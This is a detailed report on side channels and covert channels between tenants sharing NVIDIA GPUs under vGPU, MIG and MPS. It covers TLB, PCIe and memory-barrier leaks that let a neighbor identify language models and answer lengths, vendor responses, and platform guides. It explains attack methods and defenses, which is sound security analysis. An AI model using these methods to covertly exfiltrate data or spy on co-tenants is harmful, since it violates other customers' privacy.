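They found that a turn usually lasted about 3.67 million clock cycles. They equate 177,984 cycles with about 105 microseconds, which implies a clock speed of 1.7 GHz and a turn of about 2.2 milliseconds. Reading a set of eight addresses took around 20,000 cycles when the victim had pushed out all eight entries and roughly 10,000 when it had pushed out none, so each lost entry added about 1,250 cycles.

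The estimate needs several assumptions:

- The program uses its full turn of 2.2 ms.
- It needs all 2,048 third-level entries again in every turn.
- Without the fix, all those entries would have survived the neighbor's turn.
- Every lost entry costs as much to replace as in the experiment.
- Emptying the TLB takes no time in itself.

The result depends mostly on how many replacements the GPU can make at once. In the attack, 64 SMs worked in parallel, and each went through four sets one after another. An ordinary program with the same parallelism would lose 4 × 10,000 cycles per turn.

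| How the program refills the TLB | Time lost per turn | Share of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 64 SMs at once, one page per entry | 24 µs | 1% |
| 64 SMs at once, 4,096 pages of 2 MB | 47 µs | 2% |
| 64 SMs at once, all 16 small pages in every entry | 380 µs | 17% |
| One entry at a time | 1.5 ms | 70% |

The second row is closest to an AI program. An 8 GB vGPU holds 4,096 of CUDA's 2 MB pages, so the program never needs more translations than that. The third row represents a graphics program that uses 64 KB pages and touches every page the TLB can cover. Its figure is probably too high, because one page-table lookup brings 16 neighboring translations into the L2 cache, which should make the next 15 lookups faster. The last row would apply only to a program that waits for each memory access to finish before starting the next, which is a poor use of a GPU.

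The attack's timing is a check on these figures. The attack took 105 µs in total, or about 5% of a turn, to read through the whole third level, clear the two smaller levels and refill the third. A program would need to do less work just to replace its third-level entries.

Some of the assumptions make the estimate too high, because a busy neighbor already pushes out many TLB entries and so causes part of this slowdown today. The assumption that emptying the TLB takes no time makes the estimate too low, and every 22 µs it took would add another 1%. The slowdown also depends on the length of a turn. It would roughly double with turns of 1 ms, the shortest NVIDIA supports, and almost disappear with turns of 30 ms. But with 30 ms turns, a VM with two busy neighbors might wait 60 ms for its next turn, which is too long for a game or a smooth desktop.

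AI programs would probably lose a few percent of their speed, while some graphics programs might lose more than a tenth. The researchers' doubts seem reasonable for cloud gaming but too pessimistic in general. Bakita and Anderson measured an overhead of 6–15% for MIG, which NVIDIA sells as a benefit. NVIDIA could also make the clearing optional, as AMD did with its remedy for LeftoverLocals, so that only customers who wanted the protection would lose speed. Neither NVIDIA nor the researchers have published a measurement of the slowdown from clearing, and one could overturn this estimate.

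Other remedies would take longer or protect less. Jin and colleagues describe TLB designs that give each tenant fixed entries or fill entries at random, but both require new chips. A tenant can also make random memory reads to obscure its own pattern. Restoring address randomization under vGPU might also help, though they don't discuss it. The sets that revealed a hidden player stayed the same after the machine was switched off and on again, probably because programs always get the same addresses.

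Clearing the TLB would also leave another leak open. The firm detects that its turn has resumed from a jump in the clock, and the size of that jump shows roughly how long the other VM's turn lasted. Under the default best effort schedule, that length varies with the other VM's work, and Kim and colleagues identified programs from this kind of variation on GPUs without vGPU. The equal share and fixed share schedules kept the turns almost perfectly even when Jin and colleagues tested them, and operators can already choose either one.

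## Does MIG, the strongest sharing mode, keep its promise?

NVIDIA recommends MIG to customers who worry about leaks under the weaker modes, and it promises that one MIG client "cannot impact" another's work. So if a leak turns up between MIG instances, NVIDIA can't easily reply that customers should have expected it. Three research teams have found such leaks. None of the teams read another instance's memory, and MIG does divide the L2 cache as NVIDIA describes. But signals cross between instances through a TLB, through the PCIe link and through a side effect of instructions that keep memory operations in order. So far, MIG has protected each tenant's data from direct access, but it hasn't met NVIDIA's broader promise that tenants can't affect each other.

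### The last-level TLB

Zhang and colleagues looked at the TLBs because NVIDIA doesn't include them in its list of the parts that MIG separates. NVIDIA doesn't publish the layout of its TLBs either, so the researchers had to work that out first.

The researchers found the size of each TLB, and the rule that assigns addresses to its sets, by deliberately leaving outdated entries in it. Software normally clears the old translation from the TLBs when it changes a page table, but they changed an entry without doing so. They then made the GPU access a chosen group of other addresses and return to the first one. The GPU went to the old location in memory if the TLB had kept the entry, and to the new location if the other addresses had pushed it out. They repeated this with different addresses. Timing would have been less reliable, because on GPUs with MIG a hit in the first-level TLB can take about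 as long as a hit in the second or third.

The team studied whole A30 and A100 GPUs, then repeated the procedure inside MIG instances. The last-level TLB looked the same in both cases, whereas it would have looked smaller inside an instance if MIG had divided it. Further tests confirmed that one instance could evict another's TLB entries.

This sharing has little effect on ordinary programs. They rarely reach the last level because each second-level TLB on these GPUs can cover 64 GB of memory, and no instance has more than 40 GB, so an attacker has to create traffic to the last level deliberately.

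To do that, Zhang and colleagues used small overflow buffers in the last-level TLB. The TLB on these GPUs has two halves, and each half has a buffer for entries that it has just pushed out. The receiver picks 11 pages whose translations all belong in one eight-entry set of the first half, and another 11 for the second half. The set can't hold all 11 translations, so as the receiver cycles through its pages, it keeps finding the next translation in the overflow buffer. To send a 0, the sender runs through its own 11 pages in the first half, which clears the receiver's entries from that buffer. To send a 1, it does the same in the second half. The receiver's reads take less than 850 clock cycles when its entries are still in the buffer and more than 1,250 when the GPU has to consult the page table, so the receiver can read the bit by checking which half has become slow.

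The researchers tried this on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances. They opened several accounts and got three of them onto one A100. The sender and receiver accounts each had a quarter of the GPU, and the third account had the other half.

| Other work on the GPU | Speed | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 kbps | 0.23% |
| Third tenant trains an image-recognition network | 31.3 kbps | 0.22% |
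| Sender's own instance trains the same kind of network | 25.4 kbps | 0.47% |

The third tenant's training had almost no effect on the channel, as expected if normal programs rarely use the last-level TLB. Training in the sender's own instance slowed the channel because the sender had to take turns with the training job. When the GPU had no other work, adding a pause between bits eliminated errors, and the channel ran at 17.5 kbps.

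At full speed, a program hidden in the clinic's instance could send a 2,000-character letter to the law firm in about half a second. A 100 MB model would take about seven hours. Either would be a serious loss, but the attacker must first get the program into the clinic's instance.

The cloud test also showed that a company had placed separate accounts on one GPU and relied on MIG to keep them apart. Nobody has publicly documented a cloud that puts unrelated customers on one MPS server. The researchers controlled all three accounts, so they didn't show that an attacker can get onto the same GPU as a particular victim.

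They also tried a preliminary side-channel attack. They ran Prime+Probe on the shared TLB from one instance while a victim in another began training a neural network with one of six software frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. Each framework loads its model and data differently. A classifier trained on 100 recordings of each framework identified the correct one in every test, even when the victim used a different network or different training images from those recorded.

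The attack scored perfectly at identifying the victim's framework, but the framework's name is a minor secret. An attacker might use it to guess which ready-made software package the victim had installed, and then look for weaknesses in that package. Gu and colleagues also point out that the attack works only while the victim loads its model, so the firm would learn nothing from the letters the clinic writes afterwards. The covert channel is a much stronger result.

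#### NVIDIA's answer

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA told them it had opened a ticket for its development team to investigate. They had received no update by the time the paper appeared in November 2023.

The paper therefore records no decision from NVIDIA, which didn't accept the flaw, reject it or cite a documented limit. NVIDIA would have had trouble finding such a limit, because this leak conflicts more directly with its claim to have separated "the entire memory system" than any other leak between instances does.

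NVIDIA seems to have dealt with the problem in its next generation of GPUs, Hopper. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA states in its white paper on Hopper confidential computing that Hopper mitigates the TLB side channel. The first Hopper GPU, the H100, dates from 2022. If the change is in the hardware, NVIDIA probably designed it before the researchers wrote to the company, and so may already have known that the A100's TLB had a weakness.

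Zhang and colleagues built a software defense for the A30 and A100, whose TLBs can't be replaced. The operator reserves the smallest possible instance for a monitor, which watches the overflow buffers the way a receiver would. If the monitor detects unusually many disturbances, it floods the buffers with its own entries until the channel is unusable. The third tenant's training took about 79 minutes with or without the monitor. However, the operator can't rent out the monitor's instance and uses some extra electricity. Losing an instance matters on a GPU with at most seven, but a provider could run the monitor only on GPUs whose tenants don't trust each other.

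### The PCIe link

MIG gives each instance its own engine for copying data, but all the engines share one PCIe link to the rest of the server. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), a team from Penn State and Duke split an A100 into seven instances and timed copies from the server's main memory to one of them. The copy time rose roughly linearly as more of the other instances copied data at the same time.

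This gives two cooperating programs an easy way to communicate. The sender copies a block of data to signal a 1 and does nothing useful to signal a 0, while the receiver repeatedly copies small blocks and times them. The team reached 6.8 kbps with 3.3% of the bits wrong, and slowing to 93 bits per second only reduced the errors to 2.2%. This channel is slower and less accurate than the TLB channel, but it can be built without knowing the GPU's internal layout, and the team expects it to work on every GPU that connects to a server through PCIe.

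A side channel works only if the victim's use of the link reveals information. The team chose a victim running software that keeps a language model's weights in the server's main memory and fetches each part when the GPU needs it, which lets people run models too big for their GPU. The pattern of fetches differs between models. The attacker recorded the traffic from another instance every 20 milliseconds, and a classifier identified the right model out of 12 in 93.75% of cases, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

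The choice of models weakens this result. All 12 are small, older language models such as BERT and GPT-2. The largest version of BERT has about 340 million parameters and would fit easily into the 10 GB of that A100's smallest instance, so a user would not normally need to fetch its weights piece by piece. The experiment shows that the traffic is distinctive if a victim does fetch weights this way, as a victim with a very large model might. Gu and colleagues similarly object that answering requests puts little traffic on the link once a model fits in GPU memory. If the clinic's model fits in its instance, the law firm could observe only the tiny transfers that carry prompts and finished letters.

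The attacker measured this traffic by reading a counter from NVIDIA's monitoring library, which any user can call without special privileges, rather than by timing its own copies, as the covert channel does. The leak is therefore similar to CVE-2025-23290, the vGPU metrics flaw that NVIDIA accepted as a vulnerability. By the same reasoning, NVIDIA could restrict the PCIe counter and stop the attack as the team carried it out, although an attacker could still try to get the same information from timing.

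#### Did MIG ever promise to protect the link?

NVIDIA has a good defense on the narrow question of whether MIG promises to isolate the PCIe link. NVIDIA doesn't list the link among the resources each instance gets to itself, and "memory system" most naturally means the GPU's own memory. Even Gu and colleagues, who are critical of MIG, count the PCIe bus among the parts that MIG doesn't guarantee to protect.

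The defense is much weaker against the other promise, that one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". Even if that promise exempts delays too small to notice, it can't reasonably exempt copies that get slower with each additional instance copying data at the same time. A customer with no interest in security could notice this when loading large batches of images. NVIDIA never specifically promised to divide the link, but the link's behavior contradicts its general claim. It could correct this by adding a sentence to the MIG guide saying that instances compete for PCIe bandwidth.

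The team reported its findings to NVIDIA in February 2024, and NVIDIA acknowledged receipt. The paper reports nothing further, so the case provides little evidence of how NVIDIA classifies the leak.

NVIDIA could fix the leak by giving each instance a fixed portion of the link, but then the firm couldn't use the clinic's portion while the clinic was idle, and copies would usually take longer. The team suggests shaping the traffic dynamically as a compromise but hasn't built it.

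#### Video engines under MPS

Most of *Veiled Pathways* is about MPS, and in that part MIG isolates users better. NVIDIA GPUs have separate engines for encoding video, decoding video and, on some server models, decoding JPEG images. MIG gives instances their own engines. Under MPS, users share all of them, and any user can see how busy they are through the monitoring library.

Many websites start playing a video as soon as they open. The team recorded how busy the decoding engine was while a victim visited 40 such sites, and identified the right site 89% of the time from only five readings per second. Adding readings of how much GPU memory the browser had allocated raised the accuracy to 98%. Limits on how often a program may take readings have weakened other attacks of this kind, but would have to be very strict to hinder this one. As in the TIMESLICE-SANDWICH tests, the browser can't have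 been an MPS client, so the website result applies to any GPU on which one user can read an engine's activity while another browses, more than to MPS in particular.

The JPEG engine's activity leaked information about the neural network being trained. A small network finishes each batch of images quickly and soon needs the next one, which keeps the engine busy. A larger network spends longer computing, so the engine is idle more of the time. On an A100, the team could distinguish four well-known image-recognition networks this way. The attacker only had to read the counter and didn't need to run anything on the GPU.

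### Memory barriers

Gu and colleagues targeted the L2 cache, which NVIDIA explicitly promises to divide. They used an H100, which has what NVIDIA calls second-generation MIG.

The researchers first confirmed that MIG divides the L2 cache between instances. They filled every set of one instance's L2 portion with known data while another instance read, wrote and launched kernels. The other instance's activity evicted none of that data, so Prime+Probe on the cache fails between instances. The only exception was that the GPU empties every instance's L2 cache when any program's context ends. Contexts rarely end while a program is working, so this reveals little. Even when another instance continuously created and destroyed contexts, the average read slowed by less than 0.1%.

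The leak comes from *memory barriers*. A GPU may complete memory operations in a different order from the one in the program. For example, a thread may write a result and then set a flag to tell other threads that the result is ready. If the flag arrives first, the other threads read old data. A barrier between the two steps makes the thread wait until the result is in place. A barrier that must hold for the whole GPU involves the L2 cache, and on the H100 its effects reach the L2 portions of all instances.

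The team noticed this with NVIDIA's own profiler, which counts what the hardware does while a kernel runs. They profiled a kernel that only counted in a loop, and it produced about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache when it ran alone. When a program in another instance repeatedly launched kernels, the number rose to about 43,000. Nearly all the extra requests were barriers, which the counting loop couldn't have issued. The researchers concluded that launching a kernel makes the GPU carry out barriers that affect every instance. They tested this by running a kernel that issued barriers directly, and the same kind of extra requests appeared in the other instance's profile.

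A cloud customer usually can't use the profiler, so the attacker needs another way to detect barriers. Ordinary reads became about 0.6% slower on average, but single measurements varied too much to be useful. The researchers then tried a special read instruction they had found in NVIDIA's libraries. NVIDIA doesn't appear to document exactly what it does, though it seems to enforce a stricter order than a normal read. It slowed down by only 0.7%, or about 11 clock cycles, but very consistently. By issuing thousands of these reads in parallel and timing them, the attacker can tell whether someone in another instance is launching kernels.

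As a covert channel, this carries at most 1.57 kbps, so the clinic's 2,000-character letter would take about ten seconds to send instead of half a second. The side channel is more worrying, because AI programs launch kernels all the time. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 of them to answer one request. Some kernels take longer than others, so each model has its own timing pattern.

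#### Which model, and how long an answer?

Gu and colleagues recorded 20 language models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. They made 300 three-second recordings of each model with varied prompts and trained a classifier on them. Its average F1 score was 94.3%, where random guessing would be right 5% of the time. As in the other studies, the classifier can only identify models it was trained on, but most organizations use well-known models, and an attacker could keep training it on more.

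Knowing which model is running can help an attacker, because some models have known weaknesses that a prompt can exploit. Some services also choose a model according to the user's question, so an attacker who identifies the model can learn something about the question.

The other attack measures the length of an answer. The launch patterns show when the model moves from prefill, in which it processes the request, to decode, in which it produces the answer one token at a time (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). The attacker then times decode. With GPT-Neo 1.3B, 30 tokens took between 1.7 and 1.8 seconds, or almost 0.06 seconds per token. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker got the exact number of tokens right 97.4% of the time.

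The length of the request is harder to measure because a model processes the whole request at once. Measuring it was possible with GPT-Neo but very difficult with Llama-3.2 1B, which processes requests too quickly.

A long request with a short answer suggests that someone is summarizing a document, while a short request with a long answer suggests that someone is drafting a text. In the running example, each company could therefore make a fair guess at what the other uses its model for, though token counts alone wouldn't reveal details such as a diagnosis. The firm might also recognize one of the clinic's standard letters by its length if it already knew what those letters looked like, but the study didn't try anything like this.

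#### Two limits on the attack

The length attack needs a victim that handles one request at a time. Busy AI services process several requests together in a *batch*. The answers in a batch finish at different times, so the attacker sees several drops in activity and can work out the lengths, but not which request each length belongs to. The researchers argue that MIG users are likely to have light loads and use a batch size of one, since a service with many users would want a whole GPU. This seems reasonable for a clinic where a few people draft letters, but it is a guess, because the paper has no data on how customers use MIG.

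Noise from other neighbors may be the bigger problem. Every instance on the GPU can cause barriers, and the attacker can't tell which instance caused the ones it detects. When the team added neighbors that launched up to 3,000 kernels a second, the capacity of the covert channel fell from 1.57 kbps to 0.97 with one neighbor and 0.77 with two. They conclude that the channel still works. But GPT-Neo made 19,000 launches in a three-second recording, or more than 6,000 a second, at least twice the rate of the noise they tested. A third tenant running its own language model could disturb the attacker much more than their test suggests. They also measured the effect of noise only on the covert channel, not on the accuracy of the two side-channel attacks, so the results of 94.3% and 97.4% apply to a GPU that only the attacker and the victim are using.

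Even so, this is the strongest evidence that a tenant can learn something about an honest neighbor through MIG. The attack works while the victim is answering requests, not just while it loads a model. It doesn't need an accomplice or a model too big for its instance.

#### Protection for the victim

A customer who can rent a second instance on the same GPU could use it to issue barriers at random and drown out the signal, but would pay for an instance that does no useful work. The customer could instead add random barriers to its own program, but barriers slow the instance that issues them far more than they slow its neighbors. The customer could also combine many short kernels into a few long ones, leaving fewer launches to detect. Some programmers already do this for speed, but it takes a lot of work, especially for programs that rely on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, which use many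 short kernels.

### Do newer GPUs leak less?

The barrier attack was weaker on older hardware. An H200, another Hopper GPU, behaved like the H100. On the A30 and A100, from the earlier Ampere generation, a program could still send signals by issuing barriers directly, so the covert channel worked. But launching a kernel didn't cause barriers on these GPUs, so the attacks on language models failed. Copying data and freeing memory did cause barriers, so a program that does either very often might still leak information about its activity.

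| Leak between instances | Ampere (A30, A100) | Hopper (H100, H200) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | Works | Mitigated, according to NVIDIA |
| PCIe link | Works on the A100 | Expected to work |
| Barriers issued on purpose | Works | Works |
| Barriers caused by launching kernels | None | Works |

A customer who moved from an A100 to an H100 to escape the TLB leak would have traded it for another leak, which is worse for anyone running a language model. NVIDIA presumably didn't intend this. A change unrelated to isolation may have altered what happens when a kernel starts.

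Updating the software doesn't help. Gu and colleagues tested several versions of CUDA and drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025, and found no difference.

The researchers told NVIDIA about the leak on June 30, 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report on July 25 and asked them to keep it confidential for three months, then lifted the embargo on October 13. It gave them no details of any plan to fix Hopper GPUs. It briefly mentioned that Blackwell, the next generation, has stronger isolation between MIG instances, which can help mitigate the attack by lowering its signal-to-noise ratio.

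This is a "newer hardware improves it" answer. The paper doesn't record NVIDIA calling the leak expected behavior or "not a bug", as NVIDIA reportedly did with the TLB leak between VMs a few months earlier. The difference may come from the stronger wording of the MIG promise, or only from what each team chose to report.

The claim about Blackwell is also modest. A lower signal-to-noise ratio makes the signal harder to distinguish from random variation but doesn't remove it. Attackers can often compensate by averaging more measurements. If the variation is random and independent, halving the ratio means they need four times as many. The researchers took a reading every 0.2 milliseconds, or almost 300 for each token that GPT-Neo produces, which leaves room for averaging. Whether Blackwell stops the attack depends on how much weaker the signal has become, and NVIDIA gave the researchers no figure.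 Their tests covered only Ampere and Hopper. Running the same attack on a Blackwell GPU would show whether it still works, and after what happened between Ampere and Hopper, customers have good reason to want that test before they rely on the new generation.

### AMD and its similar feature

AMD's MI300X can also be split into partitions with its Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX) feature. Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPU to test, but they sent AMD their findings. AMD investigated and told them it planned to publish a security brief advising customers to keep following established practices against side channels.

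AMD seems to have published such a brief. Its list of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, includes "AMD GPU Timing-Based Side Channels", dated February 10, 2026, with no CVE identifier. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes two AMD notices from that month that have no identifiers. One is about an optical attack on a different type of chip. The other is about timing side channels that target NVIDIA products and that AMD says don't affect its own GPUs, which fits the brief on AMD's list. The title and date make it likely that this is the promised brief, but SecurityWeek doesn't name the research behind it, and other teams have also published timing attacks on NVIDIA GPUs.

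If it is the same brief, AMD went further than the researchers had been led to expect. It said that its GPUs are unaffected, which others can test, whereas advice to follow good practice would leave open whether they leak. AMD notes on its list that publishing a brief doesn't necessarily mean that its products have a problem. The claim that its GPUs are unaffected rests on AMD's own investigation, and a test of CPX by outside researchers would be stronger evidence.

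### MIG combined with confidential computing

NVIDIA makes more explicit claims about side channels for confidential computing than for MIG alone. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA claims in its Hopper white paper that the hardware protects a customer's workload and mitigates side channels through the cache and the TLB. The white paper also lists MIG with confidential computing as an official configuration.

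Whether barriers contradict the white paper depends on what counts as a "cache side channel". Most cache attacks, including Prime+Probe, depend on one program pushing out another's data, which MIG prevents. Barriers don't push anything out, but Gu and colleagues still call their method a cache attack because the barriers they detect are requests to the L2 cache. NVIDIA could argue that its claim covers only the usual type, and on a strict reading it might be right. But a hospital that reads "mitigated" in a document about protecting secrets wants to know whether its neighbors can observe its work through the cache by any method.

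The researchers couldn't test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for that combination by the time they wrote. It had released drivers for confidential computing on one GPU in February 2024 and on several GPUs together in February 2025. The researchers therefore ran their attacks on MIG without confidential computing.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode may not stop these attacks, because the attacker only detects when the clinic launches kernels and never reads its data. The mode turns off the profiler, but that makes no difference because the attack uses the clock instead. The signal would probably remain unless the mode also changes where barriers take effect. The mode may change how programs launch kernels, though, which could make the pattern harder or easier to recognize.

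A customer can avoid the question by using confidential computing on a whole GPU, where there is no neighboring instance to cause or detect a barrier, but must then pay for the whole GPU.

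## Do operators know and respect the limits?

How much a leak matters in practice depends on which tenants operators put on the same GPU, and NVIDIA's response to *PAGE404* may rest partly on an assumption about who those tenants are.

The leak in that study affects the GH200, a module that joins an NVIDIA CPU to a Hopper GPU through a version of NVLink. The GPU counts how often programs read each region of the CPU's memory, and by default the driver moves a page into GPU memory after 256 reads. All MIG instances share one pool of counters and one driver, so a tenant can detect a neighbor's activity when the tenant's own pages move late or not at all. Two cooperating programs in separate instances used this leak to exchange about 8,500 bits per second.

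NVIDIA argues that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, and the researchers object that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. That is a good answer if NVIDIA was making a point about hardware, but it doesn't address the argument if NVIDIA meant that operators don't put untrusted tenants on the same GH200. In that case, the dispute is about how operators share the machines. The researchers write that such expensive machines are "frequently shared among potentially mistrusting users", but they give no figures and report none from NVIDIA.

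### From NVIDIA's manual to the platform guides

Many operators manage their GPUs through a Kubernetes platform and learn about sharing them from that platform's guide. NVIDIA warns that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation. The platform companies' versions of this warning differ quite a bit.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stays close to NVIDIA's stated limits in *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, a guide for its Kubernetes service. AWS warns that time-slicing "does not offer memory or compute isolation" and directs customers who need either to MIG. But it explains the lack of memory isolation as a capacity problem, in which one pod can use up memory that others need. It also recommends time-slicing for development environments "where several users share a GPU".

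Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing*, written for the OpenShift AI platform, introduces the mode as a way for multiple users to work at the same time. In the next paragraph, Red Hat adds that these users share GPU memory "without strict isolation". The danger it describes is again one workload's heavy memory use. Microsoft's guide for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) warns that time-slicing lacks hardware-level isolation, which can cause "contention and unpredictable performance". It advises against both time-slicing and MPS for production work with strict service-level agreements. The clinic could easily fall outside that advice, since a small office can tolerate occasional delays in producing a letter.

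All three companies treat the missing isolation as competition for memory or computing time. That matters for any argument that NVIDIA's stated limit warned operators about a leak. AWS, one of the largest GPU operators in the world, explains "no memory isolation" in its customer guide as the risk of running out of memory. An administrator who relies on that guide has no reason to think that one tenant might identify the model another is training.

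Google softens the warning most. According to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, the guide for Google's Kubernetes service, time-slicing provides "address space isolation, performance isolation, and error isolation". The claim about address space isolation is correct, and more accurate than NVIDIA's blanket denial. The claim about performance isolation is hard to reconcile with Google's advice on the same page that such workloads must tolerate "certain performance and latency compromises". The claim about error isolation contradicts NVIDIA, which denies fault isolation. Google suggests time-slicing where full isolation might not be necessary, such as when several users are testing or prototyping.

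Google's advice on MPS is now stricter than NVIDIA's. Google still recommends MPS for "cooperative processes acting as a single application", advice that NVIDIA appears to have dropped from its own guide. A GKE administrator deciding whether to put the law firm and the clinic on one MPS server therefore gets a clearer hint from Google's documentation than from NVIDIA's.

NVIDIA also owns Run:ai, a platform for scheduling AI work on shared GPUs. In *GPU Time-Slicing*, a page for version 2.21, NVIDIA promises each workload an exact portion of GPU memory and, if the administrator turns on an extra feature, a matching portion of computing time. The page contains no warning about isolation. The feature replaces turns of about 2 ms with turns of 250 ms in a 5-second cycle, so a workload that requests half a GPU runs for 2.5 seconds per cycle.

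This feature has two settings. Under "fair", workloads can use time that their neighbors leave idle. Under "strict", each workload gets only its own portion. The strict setting should weaken the attack by Kim and colleagues, which relies on a neighbor's turn ending early when the neighbor runs out of work. NVIDIA describes the setting only as a way to divide computing time, so administrators would have to work out the privacy benefit themselves. Even under the strict setting, tenants would still share the L2 cache and last-level TLB.

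| Platform | Time-slicing | MPS | Suggests time-slicing for several users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon EKS | Warning kept, explained as memory running out | Mentioned as a way to share one MIG instance | Yes, for development |
| Red Hat OpenShift AI | Warning kept in milder words | Not covered | Yes |
| Azure Kubernetes Service | Warning kept, explained as uneven performance | "Minimal isolation" | Suggests development and testing, without mentioning users |
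| Google Kubernetes Engine | Warning replaced by three kinds of isolation | For cooperative processes | Yes, for testing and prototypes |
| NVIDIA Run:ai 2.21 | No warning on the time-slicing page | Not covered | Speaks of workloads, not users |

None of these five pages mentions side channels. NVIDIA never wrote a warning about them for the platform companies to pass on, but the companies could have added their own.

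### One request, two meanings

The guides are for administrators. A tenant usually sees only the request it writes for its own pod, and with NVIDIA's default settings, that request can contain no sign that the GPU is shared.

Suppose a small hosting company runs a Kubernetes cluster for the law firm, the clinic and other customers. The cluster has two servers with four T4 GPUs each. The company time-slices the first server with four replicas per GPU and leaves the second unshared. The first server then advertises 16 GPUs and the second advertises four, all as "nvidia.com/gpu", the standard name for an NVIDIA GPU in Kubernetes. So 16 of the 20 GPUs that Kubernetes counts are shares. If the clinic requests one "nvidia.com/gpu", its pod may land on either server and get either a share or a whole GPU. NVIDIA notes that "a typical resource request provides exclusive access to GPUs", but the clinic's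 request looks the same in both cases.

The administrator can change this with an option called "renameByDefault", which is off unless someone turns it on. NVIDIA's sample output shows the effect on a server like the first one:

| On the time-sliced server | Renaming off (default) | Renaming on |
|---|---|---|
| "nvidia.com/gpu" available | 16 | 0 |
| "nvidia.com/gpu.shared" available | None under this name | 16 |
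| Product label | Tesla-T4-SHARED | Tesla-T4 |

With renaming on, the clinic's request can only go to the second server. If that server is full, the pod waits. A customer willing to share a GPU has to request "nvidia.com/gpu.shared", and so knows that the GPU is shared but not with whom.

Renaming also breaks existing configuration files that ask for the usual name. AWS recommends leaving it off for that reason, except in clusters with both shared and dedicated GPUs, where it suggests turning it on so that workloads can choose shares explicitly. That exception applies to the hosting company. Red Hat leaves renaming off in its sample configuration. AWS does recommend the setting that rejects requests for more than one share, which protects tenants from a misunderstanding about speed. Renaming addresses the more basic question of whether they are sharing a GPU.

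#### What the clinic can find out

The clinic may not have permission to read the server's labels, because they belong to the server and not to the pod, but it can still use them to get an unshared T4. It can request "nvidia.com/gpu" and require a server whose product label is exactly "Tesla-T4". With default naming, NVIDIA's software adds "-SHARED" to a shared server's product label, so that server doesn't match. With renaming on, the shared server has the plain label but doesn't offer "nvidia.com/gpu". The request therefore works under either setting, as long as the administrator hasn't changed the labels by hand.

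A clinic that didn't take this precaution can look for evidence of sharing from inside its pod. Every GPU has a unique identifier, and AWS tells administrators to check that time-slicing works by printing the identifier from several pods and confirming that they match. The clinic could print its own identifier, but it would also need the firm's to compare them.

The clinic could also use the attackers' methods to check whether it is sharing a GPU. If NVIDIA's monitoring tool shows that the GPU is busy while the clinic's own program is idle, someone else is using it. If a short calculation sometimes takes about 2 ms longer than usual, the GPU has probably run another program in the meantime. Both tests can miss another user who is inactive during the test.

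These checks also don't cover sharing below the level of Kubernetes. NVIDIA supports time-slicing on virtual machines that have a vGPU. Kubernetes counts the vGPU as one whole GPU, but it is already only part of a physical GPU.

Under time-slicing, the hosting company also can't use NVIDIA's data center monitoring software to attribute GPU activity to individual containers. If the clinic complained that a neighbor seemed to be probing the GPU, the company could see from the software's metrics that the GPU was busy, but not which container was responsible.

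#### Arrangements that make sharing visible

Google lets workloads request time-slicing or MPS with two labels, one for the mode and one for the maximum number of users per GPU. On Autopilot clusters, where Google manages the servers, the workload's specification sets up the sharing. Google rejects a workload that gives only one of the labels, so whoever writes the specification has to state the mode. On Standard clusters, the administrator chooses the sharing mode when creating a group of servers.

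NVIDIA's newer Kubernetes driver restricts sharing further. According to AWS, pods share a GPU through it only if they refer to the same claim, and a claim works only within one *namespace*, the usual way to separate teams or customers in a cluster. If the hosting company gave the firm and the clinic separate namespaces, they couldn't end up on the same GPU this way by accident. But time-slicing through this driver is still an early test feature that administrators must enable, and developers have proposed allowing GPU sharing across namespaces. *GPU sharing*, the Kubernetes project's page for explaining the modes and their trade-offs, was still a "coming soon" notice in May 2026.

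### Which clouds rent out parts of a GPU?

Jin and colleagues named four public clouds that rent out VMs with vGPUs: Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr. All four have documented such products. Microsoft offers VMs with as little as a sixth of an A10, the GPU model that Jin and colleagues attacked. Alibaba Cloud's *vGPU-accelerated instance families* go down to a twelfth of an A10, and Tencent Cloud sells quarters and halves of a GPU. Vultr offered shares as small as a twentieth of a GPU in an introduction that was still online in November 2025.

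AWS and Google have since joined them. In 2025, AWS began selling eighths of an L4, a newer and smaller data-center GPU (AWS, *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs*, 2025). Google offered a preview of halves, quarters and eighths of an RTX PRO 6000 in March 2026 (Lohmeyer, *Google Cloud and NVIDIA expand AI innovation across industries at GTC 2026*, 2026). The product left preview at a Google conference later that year, though at first in only one zone (Strzelczyk, *G4 Fractional VMs are now available on Google Cloud!*). Both launches came after March 2025, when NVIDIA decided that the TLB leak between VMs was not a bug. It isn't public whether either company knew about the leak.

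| Provider | GPU | Smallest share | GPU memory in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vultr (2025) | A100 | 1/20 | 4 GB |
| Alibaba Cloud | A10 | 1/12 | 2 GB |
| AWS | L4 | 1/8 | 3 GB |
| Google Cloud | RTX PRO 6000 | 1/8 | 12 GB |
| Microsoft Azure | A10 | 1/6 | 4 GB |
| Tencent Cloud | A10 | 1/4 | 6 GB |

Other sellers, large and small, do the same. Huawei Cloud offers machines with a T4 divided through vGPU, according to its *GPU-accelerated ECSs*. CloudRift, a small GPU cloud, uses MIG together with vGPU for its fractional NVIDIA GPUs, according to *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV* (Trifonov and Strumecki, 2026).

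A customer often has to work out which mode it is renting. AWS lists the L4's server family among those without MIG, so customers renting an eighth of an L4 must take turns on the SMs. Google rents eighths of the RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA divides into at most four MIG slices, so a customer with an eighth must take turns with at least one other VM whenever the GPU is full. Customers with a half or a quarter might have a slice to themselves, but Lohmeyer's announcement mentions only "vGPU technology", which could mean vGPU with or without MIG.

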